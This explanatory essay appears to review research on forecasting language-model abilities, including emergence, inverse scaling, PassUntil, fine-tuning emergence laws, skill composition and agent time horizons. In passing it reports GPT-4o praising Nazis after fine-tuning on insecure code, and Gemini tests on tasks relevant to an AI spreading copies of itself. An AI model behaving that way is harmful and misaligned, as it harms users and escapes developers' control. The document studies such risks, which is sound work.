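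In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. The smallest models all failed. Beyond a minimum size, a few runs succeeded, and the share of successful runs grew gradually as the models got larger. But the most common score jumped from low to high. Someone who trained only one model of each size would probably have seen a jump, even though the chance of success changed smoothly.

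Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and the chance of success is 30% for a small model, 60% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. Averaged over many seeds, the scores rise steadily from 27% to 54% to 81%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has about a 25% chance of seeing scores of 0%, 0% and 90%, which looks like a sudden jump. The researcher also has an 18% chance of seeing a larger model score worse than a smaller one.

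Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, which can change gradually, rather than by whether the whole sum was right. The models still fell into two groups.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took public Qwen2.5 models and reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values, using 80 different seeds. They then continued training the models on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher. Much of the difference among the smaller models therefore came from whether they had learned how to answer multiple-choice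 questions.

All 80 of the models' training loss values fell in a single cluster, with no such split. Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, the developer could not have predicted which group a model would be in. At best, a forecaster could give a probability of success, and estimating it would take many training runs near the size at which the ability appears.

These results come from resetting two parts of a finished model rather than training it from the start, so they may not apply to full-scale pretraining. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds evidence from complete but small training runs of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for a task.

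The work on seeds is hard to reconcile with the results of Du and colleagues, whose models began to improve at about the same loss despite their different sizes. If luck had strongly affected when each model learned, the results should have been more scattered. Luck may matter less for larger models, since Zhao and colleagues found that success became more reliable as models grew. Settling this for the largest models would require training several copies of them with different seeds.

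The broader dispute about metrics is partly settled. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic, but it does not explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, agrees and considers it an open question which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one metric but improves smoothly under a finer one.

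### Scores that fall as models grow

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it attracted 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes of $5,000. Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize, and many of the tasks lacked convincing evidence that failure would matter in the real world. Contestants tested their tasks on GPT-3, and the organisers then checked them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to rule out results specific to one model family.

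McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why scores fell:

- **Memorised text.** When told to repeat a sentence that contains a typo, larger models more often correct the typo.
- **Imitation of human mistakes.** Larger models did worse at inferring that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false". Every correct answer in this task was "Yes", so small models may have scored near 100% simply because they favoured that word.
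- **An easier task that resembles the real one.** One question asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Small models guess, while larger ones know that a beagle is a dog but overlook the "not".
- **Misleading examples.** The worked examples in the prompt are correct, but they also fit a simpler rule that gives the wrong answer to the final question.

Contestants were looking for tasks with falling scores, so the 11 winning tasks are little evidence of how common such tasks are. They do show that a lower pretraining loss can come with worse performance on a task that people find easy.

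Many of the declines reversed at larger scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. Scores fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on the four tasks where scores had kept falling.

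Wei, Kim and colleagues think the easier task may explain the U shape, though they call this explanation speculative and did not test it. In their explanation, small models can't do either task and score near chance. Medium-sized models do the easier one and so give wrong answers, while large models can do the real one. If this is right, a score well below chance is a more hopeful sign than a score at chance, because the model can already tell the options apart. A forecaster still can't tell from that score how large a model must be before it gets the answers right.

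The largest model can still do poorly on a task with a U-shaped curve. On the task with typos, the largest PaLM model's score was close to or below the smallest one's. Trends can also reverse in the other direction. In a task where the prompt tells the model to ignore any later instructions, performance first improved with size and then got worse.

Using more compute after training can also lower scores. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. A forecast based on short reasoning could therefore be too high for the same model when it reasons for longer.

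### GPT-4 and Hindsight Neglect

One of the winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its expected value instead of its outcome. The prompt starts with ten examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In one question that follows, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he plays and wins $5. Playing was a bad decision because the expected value was −$46.70. A model that has learned only to check whether the person won gets all ten examples right but gives the wrong answer about David.

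The contest models' scores started near chance and fell below it at around 10²² FLOP. PaLM's scores fell and then recovered strongly. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also reversed the decline, and used the task to illustrate that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

Anyone extrapolating from the falling scores of smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction. The PaLM results, published four months before GPT-4's release, gave outsiders some reason to expect a recovery. But only six of the 11 tasks showed a U-shaped trend, so outsiders could not confidently predict a recovery on any particular task. OpenAI did not report a forecast for this task.

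It is also unclear how much of the recovery came from scale, since McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4 before or after reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4 also did not recover on everything. They show it correcting a spelling mistake in a sentence it should have repeated exactly.

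## Finding early signs of an ability in small models

Small models can improve at a task even while all of them score zero on a test of it. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost always score zero on a test that allows one attempt, as will a model that can never solve it. Researchers have tried to tell such models apart by sampling many more answers, by fine-tuning the models on the task, and by measuring how well they predict the text of a correct solution.

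### Counting rare successes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called PassUntil. It needs a series of small models, a set of problems and an automatic way to check answers. A model answers the same problem repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, until it has answered correctly r times. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and gave up on a problem after, for example, 100,000 attempts.

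Suppose the true success rate is 1 in 10,000. The first correct answer takes 10,000 attempts on average, but the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is only 63% for 10,000 attempts and 95% for about 30,000. To measure the rate with a typical error of 10%, the tester needs about 100 successes, or a million attempts on each problem.

Stopping after one success also biases the estimate upward, because a lucky success on the tenth attempt gives an estimated rate of 10%. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the estimates would average about nine times the true rate when sampling stops at the first success, and about twice the true rate when it stops at the second. Averaging over many problems doesn't remove this bias.

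To forecast a larger model, Hu and colleagues used a formula much like the one that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied to all-or-nothing scoring:

success rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. Suppose each doubling of N cuts the negative logarithm of the success rate by 20%. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts then needs four doublings to reach 2.3% and eight to reach 21%. An ordinary test would show a sudden jump, but the same formula describes the whole rise.

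Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mix of code and other text. They fitted the formula to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rates of the largest. They tried one version with a single curve for the whole test and another with a separate curve for each problem. For problems that small models hardly ever solved, the second version used the loss on the reference answer.

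| Test | Training text | Actual | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | mixed | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | mixed | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | mixed | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, the best of the four results, where the prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value. On Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a string of emojis, the same method was off by 19%. The extrapolation was also short. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the 1.5-billion one.

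It is safer to treat the HumanEval prediction as a backtest. According to the abstract, it came "before training starts", but the paper describes training both series first and then predicting the largest model's result from the others, and it gives no dated record of a forecast.

The formula failed on eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns in the prompt. On five of them, success rates rose increasingly faster than the formula predicted, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues could fit the accelerating curves afterwards by assuming that two mechanisms in the model compete to solve the task, but they call their test of this idea superficial.

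PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide any small improvement.

### Fine-tuning weak models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models score above chance on it. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They describe this with an "emergence law":

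score = A·max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E(D) is the threshold loss at which scores start to rise. B is the score before the threshold, A is the steepness of the rise, and k, α and C determine how the threshold changes with D. The forecaster takes snapshots of a small model from different points in pretraining, fine-tunes each on different amounts of data, and fits all the constants together. The forecaster then sets D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt to get the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

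Suppose the threshold is a loss of 2.0 with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1.9 with 1,000 and 1.8 with 100. If the pattern continues, the threshold will be 1.7 for a model given only ten examples in its prompt. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.75 can observe the first three thresholds and predict the fourth, even though all its models still score at chance when prompted.

Snell and colleagues tested the law on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted it to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then left out the better snapshots to see how early a prediction could succeed. On MMLU, the first model past the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute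 as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

These leads are modest, and a margin of 0.1 is generous. In Snell and colleagues' conversion for Meta's Llama 2 models, a difference of 0.15 separates 70 billion parameters from about 325 billion. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though it used a better snapshot than the earliest successful prediction. The randomness in training described in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* may also affect the fit.

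The Llama 2 figure comes from the example closest to a forecast for an untrained model. On APPS, a difficult programming test, the largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because they didn't have a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2.

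"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" forecasts abilities in models trained with about four times the compute of those it tests. The paper compares this range with the 1,000 times in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which covered problems that small models could already sometimes solve. The researchers don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability the model already has or speed up the learning of a new one. They suspect the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

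### Scoring how a model reads an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow someone else's solution. If a model gives "9" a high probability after the words "the sum of the digits is divisible by" in an expert's proof, it has probably learned something relevant, even if it couldn't have written the proof.

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) measured a small model's loss on each token of solutions written by a stronger model, giving more weight to tokens that the stronger model had been confident about. The weighting was meant to reduce the influence of formatting and arbitrary wording. The paper then related the weighted loss of a model with 1 billion parameters to the test scores of a model with 13 billion, trained on the same amount of text. Across six tests, predictions for held-out data had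 a mean absolute error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.7 for predictions based on the small model's own test scores.

Koh and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the small model before testing it. On the four tests with results for both approaches, this did slightly worse than using the model's ordinary scores. This doesn't refute the emergence law, because they used the fine-tuned scores directly and didn't extrapolate across different amounts of fine-tuning data. Their own method can't forecast the first model of a new size, because fitting the curve requires scores from the large model at other points in its training.

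In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and other institutions used a method that doesn't need the stronger model's probabilities, so it also works with solutions written by humans. The model reads a problem and its solution once, without generating any text. At each token, the researchers record measures such as whether the solution's token was among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain the model was. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 "proxy metrics".

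They used these metrics to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult tests in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. They trained a ranking formula on four of the tests, using 60% of the models, then ranked all 18 models on the other two tests. They repeated this for every possible pair of held-out tests. The average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.36 for the models' loss on web text.

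The comparison with loss is somewhat unfair, because the 18 models came from six families that split text into tokens differently. All 18 were already trained, and some had tens of billions of parameters, so the experiment tested a way to choose between existing models. It doesn't show that running a solution through a small model can predict what a larger one will do.

The Mila researchers came closer to forecasting with OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published snapshots from its training. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 of 1.4 million training steps and used them to predict the final scores on ten multiple-choice tests. The average error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute, although proxy metrics gave the best prediction on only five of the ten tests. The researchers tested the method on a single run that had already finished, and a developer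 using it would have to start training the model to get a forecast.

### Ranking options and predicting scores

Many developers want to know which of several options is best, such as which collection of text to train on. Ranking the options is easier than predicting their scores because errors that affect every option equally don't change the order. For example, if a method predicts 40% and 45% for two models that go on to score 50% and 55%, both predictions are 10 points too low, but their order is right.

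Koh and colleagues fitted their curve on one collection of text and used it to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. They predicted a score of 54.3% on CommonsenseQA, but the model scored 44.6%. Although the prediction was almost 10 points too high, it was still below the 60.4% scored by the model trained on the first collection, so they picked the better collection.

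In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often small models correctly predict which of two collections of training data is better for a larger model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at a small size also did so at the largest size. Comparisons between models with 150 million parameters, which used about 2% of the largest model's compute, were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

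Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of scaling laws, and none led to better choices than ranking the collections at one small size with the same compute. Predicting the actual scores was harder. When they fitted the laws to every smaller size, the best version missed the largest model's scores by 2.6 points on average and the worst by 65, even though the second-largest models had used over 40% as much compute as the largest.

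For some abilities, it was hard to tell from small models which collection was better. On HumanEval and another programming test, choosing between collections by the small models' accuracy was little better than chance. Choosing by the probability they gave to the correct answer was right about 80% of the time. On two mathematics tests, one of them GSM8K, using this probability instead of accuracy made no difference.

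The Mila researchers tried their proxy metrics on the same 25 collections. With their best metric, they picked the better collection more than 85% of the time, using small models trained with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Getting comparable results from the small models' test scores took about 10,000 times as much compute, more than a tenth of the target's.

But they chose the best of 80 metrics after seeing the results, and a developer would have to choose one beforehand. The choice isn't obvious, because the best metric for ranking collections gives more weight to common tokens, while the best single metric for ranking the 18 reasoning models gives more weight to rare ones.

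A ranking can also reverse when the developer changes how the models train. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 125 million parameters on a public collection and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original collection gave better results at one learning rate, but the other version did better when the rate was raised slightly. Developers normally tune the learning rate for the large run, so a small comparison at one fixed rate may favour the wrong collection.

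Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models with a tiny learning rate. The effect of a large step depends on details of how the loss changes around the model's current parameters, which differ between collections of text. Tiny steps mostly show whether the text moves the model in a useful direction. When small models were trained with about a thirtieth of a common learning rate, their ranking of 23 collections had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models of 1 billion parameters.

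According to Wang and colleagues, data teams at leading AI companies routinely use small models to rank possible training texts before training a large model. But a company normally trains its large model only on the text it chose, so it never finds out whether another would have been better. *DataDecide* could check this because all its target models were small. Training each one took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over 100,000 times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

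A correct ranking may not be enough for a safety decision. A developer who knows which of two collections will produce a model that is better at biology still doesn't know whether either model could help someone make a weapon.

### Abilities without a test

All these methods require somebody to name an ability and write a test for it first. PassUntil needs problems whose answers a computer can check, the emergence law needs examples for fine-tuning, and proxy metrics need written solutions. These methods could be useful for a known danger, if experts can write suitable problems. They would not have revealed that GPT-4o would praise Nazis after fine-tuning on insecure code, because nobody had thought to test for it.

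This requirement still applies when researchers look inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* studies induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. Earlier research had shown that part of the network first learns to look at the previous token. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, this happened a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run.

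The researcher then fixed a forecasting rule before training 20 new models, ten with a different design and data setting and ten on a different artificial language. The predicted range contained the true time in 19 of the 20. However, each forecast came partway through training, once the early sign had appeared.

Even this sign could mislead. The researcher built another artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a different reason, and trained ten models in a way that prevented induction from developing. The original rule wrongly predicted induction in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early signs of copying in the model's output, but the researcher had to know which ability to look for to design that check.

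## Predicting a complex ability from its component skills

To predict performance on a task that no model can yet complete, a forecaster can try breaking the task into steps that models can already attempt. The forecaster estimates the success rate on each step, then combines the rates into an estimate for the whole task, which is the harder part.

### Multiplying success rates

Suppose a task has five steps and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all five with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the steps succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on the same piece of knowledge, the probability is 60%. It could also be zero, if every attempt fails at least one step but the failed step varies between attempts.

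The chance that a model completes a task with several steps is the chance that it succeeds at the first step, times the chance that it succeeds at the second given that it succeeded at the first, and so on. Forecasters rarely know these conditional chances, so they multiply each step's overall success rate instead. This gives too low an estimate when some versions of a task are easier than others. For example, if a model succeeds at 90% of steps on half the versions of a five-step task and 30% on the rest, its average is 60% per step. Multiplying that average over five steps gives an estimate of about 8%, but the model completes about 30% of the tasks.

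As with all-or-nothing scoring of long answers, a small error in the rate per step also becomes a larger one in the result.

### From lower loss to combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, instead start from the loss and work out how well a model must be able to combine skills. They consider only the excess loss, the part above the minimum in a scaling law. In one of their examples, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers know that "they" means the councillors, so a model that gives each group a 50% chance has an excess loss of one bit.

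The theory treats text as a collection of short pieces. Understanding a piece requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a long list, and multiple-choice questions can test that understanding. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's loss on these questions closely follows its excess loss on ordinary text. They define competence on a skill as one minus the model's error rate on pieces that require it.

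When excess loss falls, the model makes mistakes on fewer pieces, but those mistakes might all involve the same few skills. Random mixing limits how concentrated they can be, because a piece that needs one weak skill also needs several others. The theorem requires

kθ·[αβ log β + (1 − αβ) log((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))] > H(θ)

Here k is the number of skills per piece, θ is the share of pieces with mistakes, and H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), which reflects the number of ways to choose those pieces. If the condition holds, then for at least a fraction 1 − α of skills, at most a fraction βθ of the pieces that need the skill contain mistakes. For example, if 10% of pieces contain mistakes and each piece needs eight skills, then for at least 80% of skills, no more than about 31% of the pieces that need the skill contain mistakes. With 16 skills per piece, the limit is about 24%.

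Arora and Goyal extend this guarantee to pairs of skills by joining the pieces of text two at a time. A joined piece uses k random pairs of skills and is up to twice as likely to contain a mistake as a single piece. Halving the excess loss offsets this increase, so the guarantee for pairs matches the earlier one for single skills. Halving it again gives the same guarantee for sets of four. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, excess loss roughly halves when parameters and training tokens both grow tenfold, which takes about 100 times as much compute.

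A list of 10,000 skills contains over 400 trillion sets of four, too many for the training text to include. A model that is competent on a large share of these sets must therefore be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen. This is a good reason to expect new combined abilities, but a developer can't use it to predict which ones will appear, because Arora and Goyal's guarantee covers most combinations without ensuring any particular one. The guarantee also applies only to text like the training text. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that they can't predict how quickly loss will fall in a particular subject, such as mathematics. Their guarantees are lower bounds, so actual abilities may improve faster.

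### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix*. They chose 101 language skills and 100 topics, and asked models to write a few sentences on a random topic using a random set of skills. For example, a model had to write at most two sentences about sewing that included a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". When the researchers tried versions with four skills themselves, they took more than seven minutes on average.

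GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own. Models had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted. The stricter version left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill the answer named. The table shows how often models got full marks.

| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-4, stricter version | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 20% | 2% |
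| 4 | 52% | 48% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 4% | not tested |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

Yu and colleagues estimated how many of these combinations a large public collection of web text could contain. They concluded that over a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used combinations that were not in the collection. They assumed that skills occur independently in text, which they checked only for pairs, and used the public collection in place of OpenAI's secret training data.

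Skill-Mix also shows a problem with multiplying success rates. When a task required two skills, GPT-4 earned credit for 96% of them on average. Multiplying that rate across six skills (0.96⁶) predicts that it would manage all six in 78% of cases, but it did so in only 29%. Its average credit on six-skill tasks had fallen to 84%, and 0.84⁶ is about 35%. Most of the error therefore comes from assuming that a skill is as easy to use alongside five others as alongside one.

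These results agree only broadly with Arora and Goyal's theory. Larger LLaMA-2 models usually did better, but results from three models in one family aren't enough to test the theory's prediction that the number of skills a model can combine doubles with each hundredfold increase in compute.

### Combined abilities that appear late

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small image generators to draw circles or triangles, in red or blue, large or small. They controlled all the training data, which included only four of the eight combinations.

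The models first learned to draw the combinations they had seen, then those that differed from a training example in one attribute. They took about 40 passes through the data to learn to draw a small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two attributes. They learned shape and size early but couldn't draw the whole image correctly until they learned colour, much later. A forecaster who averaged progress on the three attributes would have expected the combined ability too soon.

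Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct. Like all-or-nothing scoring, this rule accounts for some of the sudden rise in the score. But a small red triangle is still wrong when the user asked for a small blue one, so users would see the same delay before the model produced correct images.

They describe the delay with a simple formula. If a model has probability p of learning any one component in each time step, and needs n components, the probability that it has learned them all by time t is

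(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, a model has at least an even chance of having learned one component after 7 steps, all of 10 components after 26, and all of 100 after 48. Combined abilities appear later and more abruptly than single components, but 100 components take only about seven times as long as one. The formula assumes that a model learns the components independently and never forgets them.

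In another experiment, the training images included both values of every attribute, but in combinations that made shape hard to separate from the other attributes. The model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on one missing combination didn't fix this, and fine-tuning on others erased what the model had learned. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models, but the experiment shows that a model can be trained on every component and still fail to combine them.

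### Ability scores from public models

Components can be general abilities as well as steps in a task. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, estimated a few general ability scores from models' results on simple tests, then used those scores to predict results on harder ones. They used public models, so they didn't have to train any.

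They collected the scores of 77 models on tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The largest, a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80%. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming. The formula for a harder test is

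score ≈ h·σ(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's ability scores, σ is the S-shaped function used in earlier sections, and h, a and the b's are fitted constants. Within a model family, the ability scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Some families reach higher scores with the same compute, so compute alone predicts poorly across families.

Adding the scores allows strength in one ability to make up for weakness in another. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 1, a is −2 and h is 1. A model with ability scores of 2, 1 and 0 has a predicted score of 62%, and so does one with scores of 1, 1 and 1, because the first model's greater general ability fully makes up for its weaker programming. If success rates are multiplied across a chain of necessary steps instead, a rate of zero on any step means failure.

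Ruan and colleagues tested the method on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks for agents, models that take actions over many rounds. They held out the top 10% of models on each, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. They report that their predictions from much weaker models were accurate. Scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had a large weight in the predictions for both collections, which suggests that programming matters for agents.

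This is encouraging, but very few models were held out. The predictions also used GPT-4's own scores on the simple tests, which are only available after training. A developer forecasting an untrained model would first have to predict its ability scores from compute, and errors in those scores would carry over into the agent forecast.

Ruan and colleagues also registered predictions in May 2024 and checked them on 20 models released by September, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well on tasks that earlier research had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. On GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting, they were "a bit off" but still better than predictions from compute. The models were pretrained but not instruction-tuned, so the check is stronger evidence about short tests than about agents. The study left the use of more computation at answer time to future work, and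 the fitted weights may not hold for agents that rely on it.

### Estimating an agent's success from milestones

Testers can also divide a long task into milestones and test the agent on each one separately, starting from a prepared state. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimated success rate for the whole task, even if the agent has never completed it.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues used this method in 2024 to test whether models could carry out tasks relevant to spreading copies of themselves. On one task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task.

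Under the same statistical assumptions, ten failures on the whole task would give an upper bound of only about 28%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 2,700 this way would take roughly 10,000 failed attempts, so the milestone method saves a great deal of testing. But its low bound depends on whether the prepared states are a fair substitute for those an agent reaches by itself. An agent that wrote the code for one milestone may find the next easier than an agent that starts with someone else's code.

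According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that estimates from milestones can underestimate the agent's success rate on the whole task. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, because a developer could conclude that a model is safe when it isn't.

### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to avoid listing the steps at all. The evaluation organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and measured their difficulty by how long they took people. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute of human work in a task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

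2^(−t/T)

where T is the length at which it succeeds half the time, also called its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. From this, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15, and a 99% horizon of less than a minute. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many necessary steps and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%.

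Later analysis did not support a constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve,

exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale and κ = 1 gives Ord's formula. Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

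For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant rate predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks and 6% on four-hour tasks. With κ = 0.7, the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, but it succeeds on 16% of four-hour tasks. The constant-rate model therefore overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones.

Zhao shows that the curve of success rate against task length can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems much less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first because it has already failed almost all the hard tasks by then. Ord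 had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Repeated attempts at the same task help separate these explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For some leading models the rates seemed to rise, but that conclusion holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple calculations. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in 72% when the same steps began a 48-step task. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task than on a task that ended at step 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause much of the difference. These weren't agent tasks, but in both Skill-Mix and Zhao's experiments, the success rate on a small task overestimated how well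 models did on the same component in a larger one.

### Missing steps and other ways to succeed

A forecaster may also leave out a component. If five listed steps each have a success rate of 95%, the estimated success rate for the whole task is 77%. If the task also requires noticing that a data file is corrupt, which the model does 10% of the time, the true rate is about 8%. Such steps are easy to overlook because people do them without thinking.

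Recovery from errors, by contrast, raises the completion rate. In the five-step task with 60% success per step, an agent that notices every failure and retries the step once succeeds at 84% of steps and completes 42% of tasks instead of 8%. If it notices only half its failures, it completes 19%. A test of single steps that stops at the first mistake would not measure this ability.

An agent may also succeed in a way that no person would. Suppose the milestones for breaking into a computer follow an expert's analysis of its software, but the agent tries thousands of passwords instead. Its success rate on the milestones could be zero even if it usually gets in. Human working time can mislead in the same way. Ord notes that computers can quickly do some mathematics that takes people a very long time.

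Skills can also replace one another. A model that is bad at long multiplication but good at programming can write a short program to do the multiplication. A forecaster who multiplied the model's arithmetic and programming scores together would wrongly predict failure, because the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself.

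## Gains after pretraining and trends over time

Post-training can raise a model's test scores a lot without changing its pretraining loss, so a forecaster can predict the loss exactly and still badly underestimate how well the finished model will perform. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures showing the size of these gains.

### Same loss, different scores

After Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models in November, Kaplan answered in December with a loss curve for Anthropic's. Kaplan also compared losses with scores on a capability index, which is a single number for each model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The index was Anthropic's internal version of the one made by the research group Epoch AI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported the figures for four OpenAI models:

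| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.903 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.903 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.903 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

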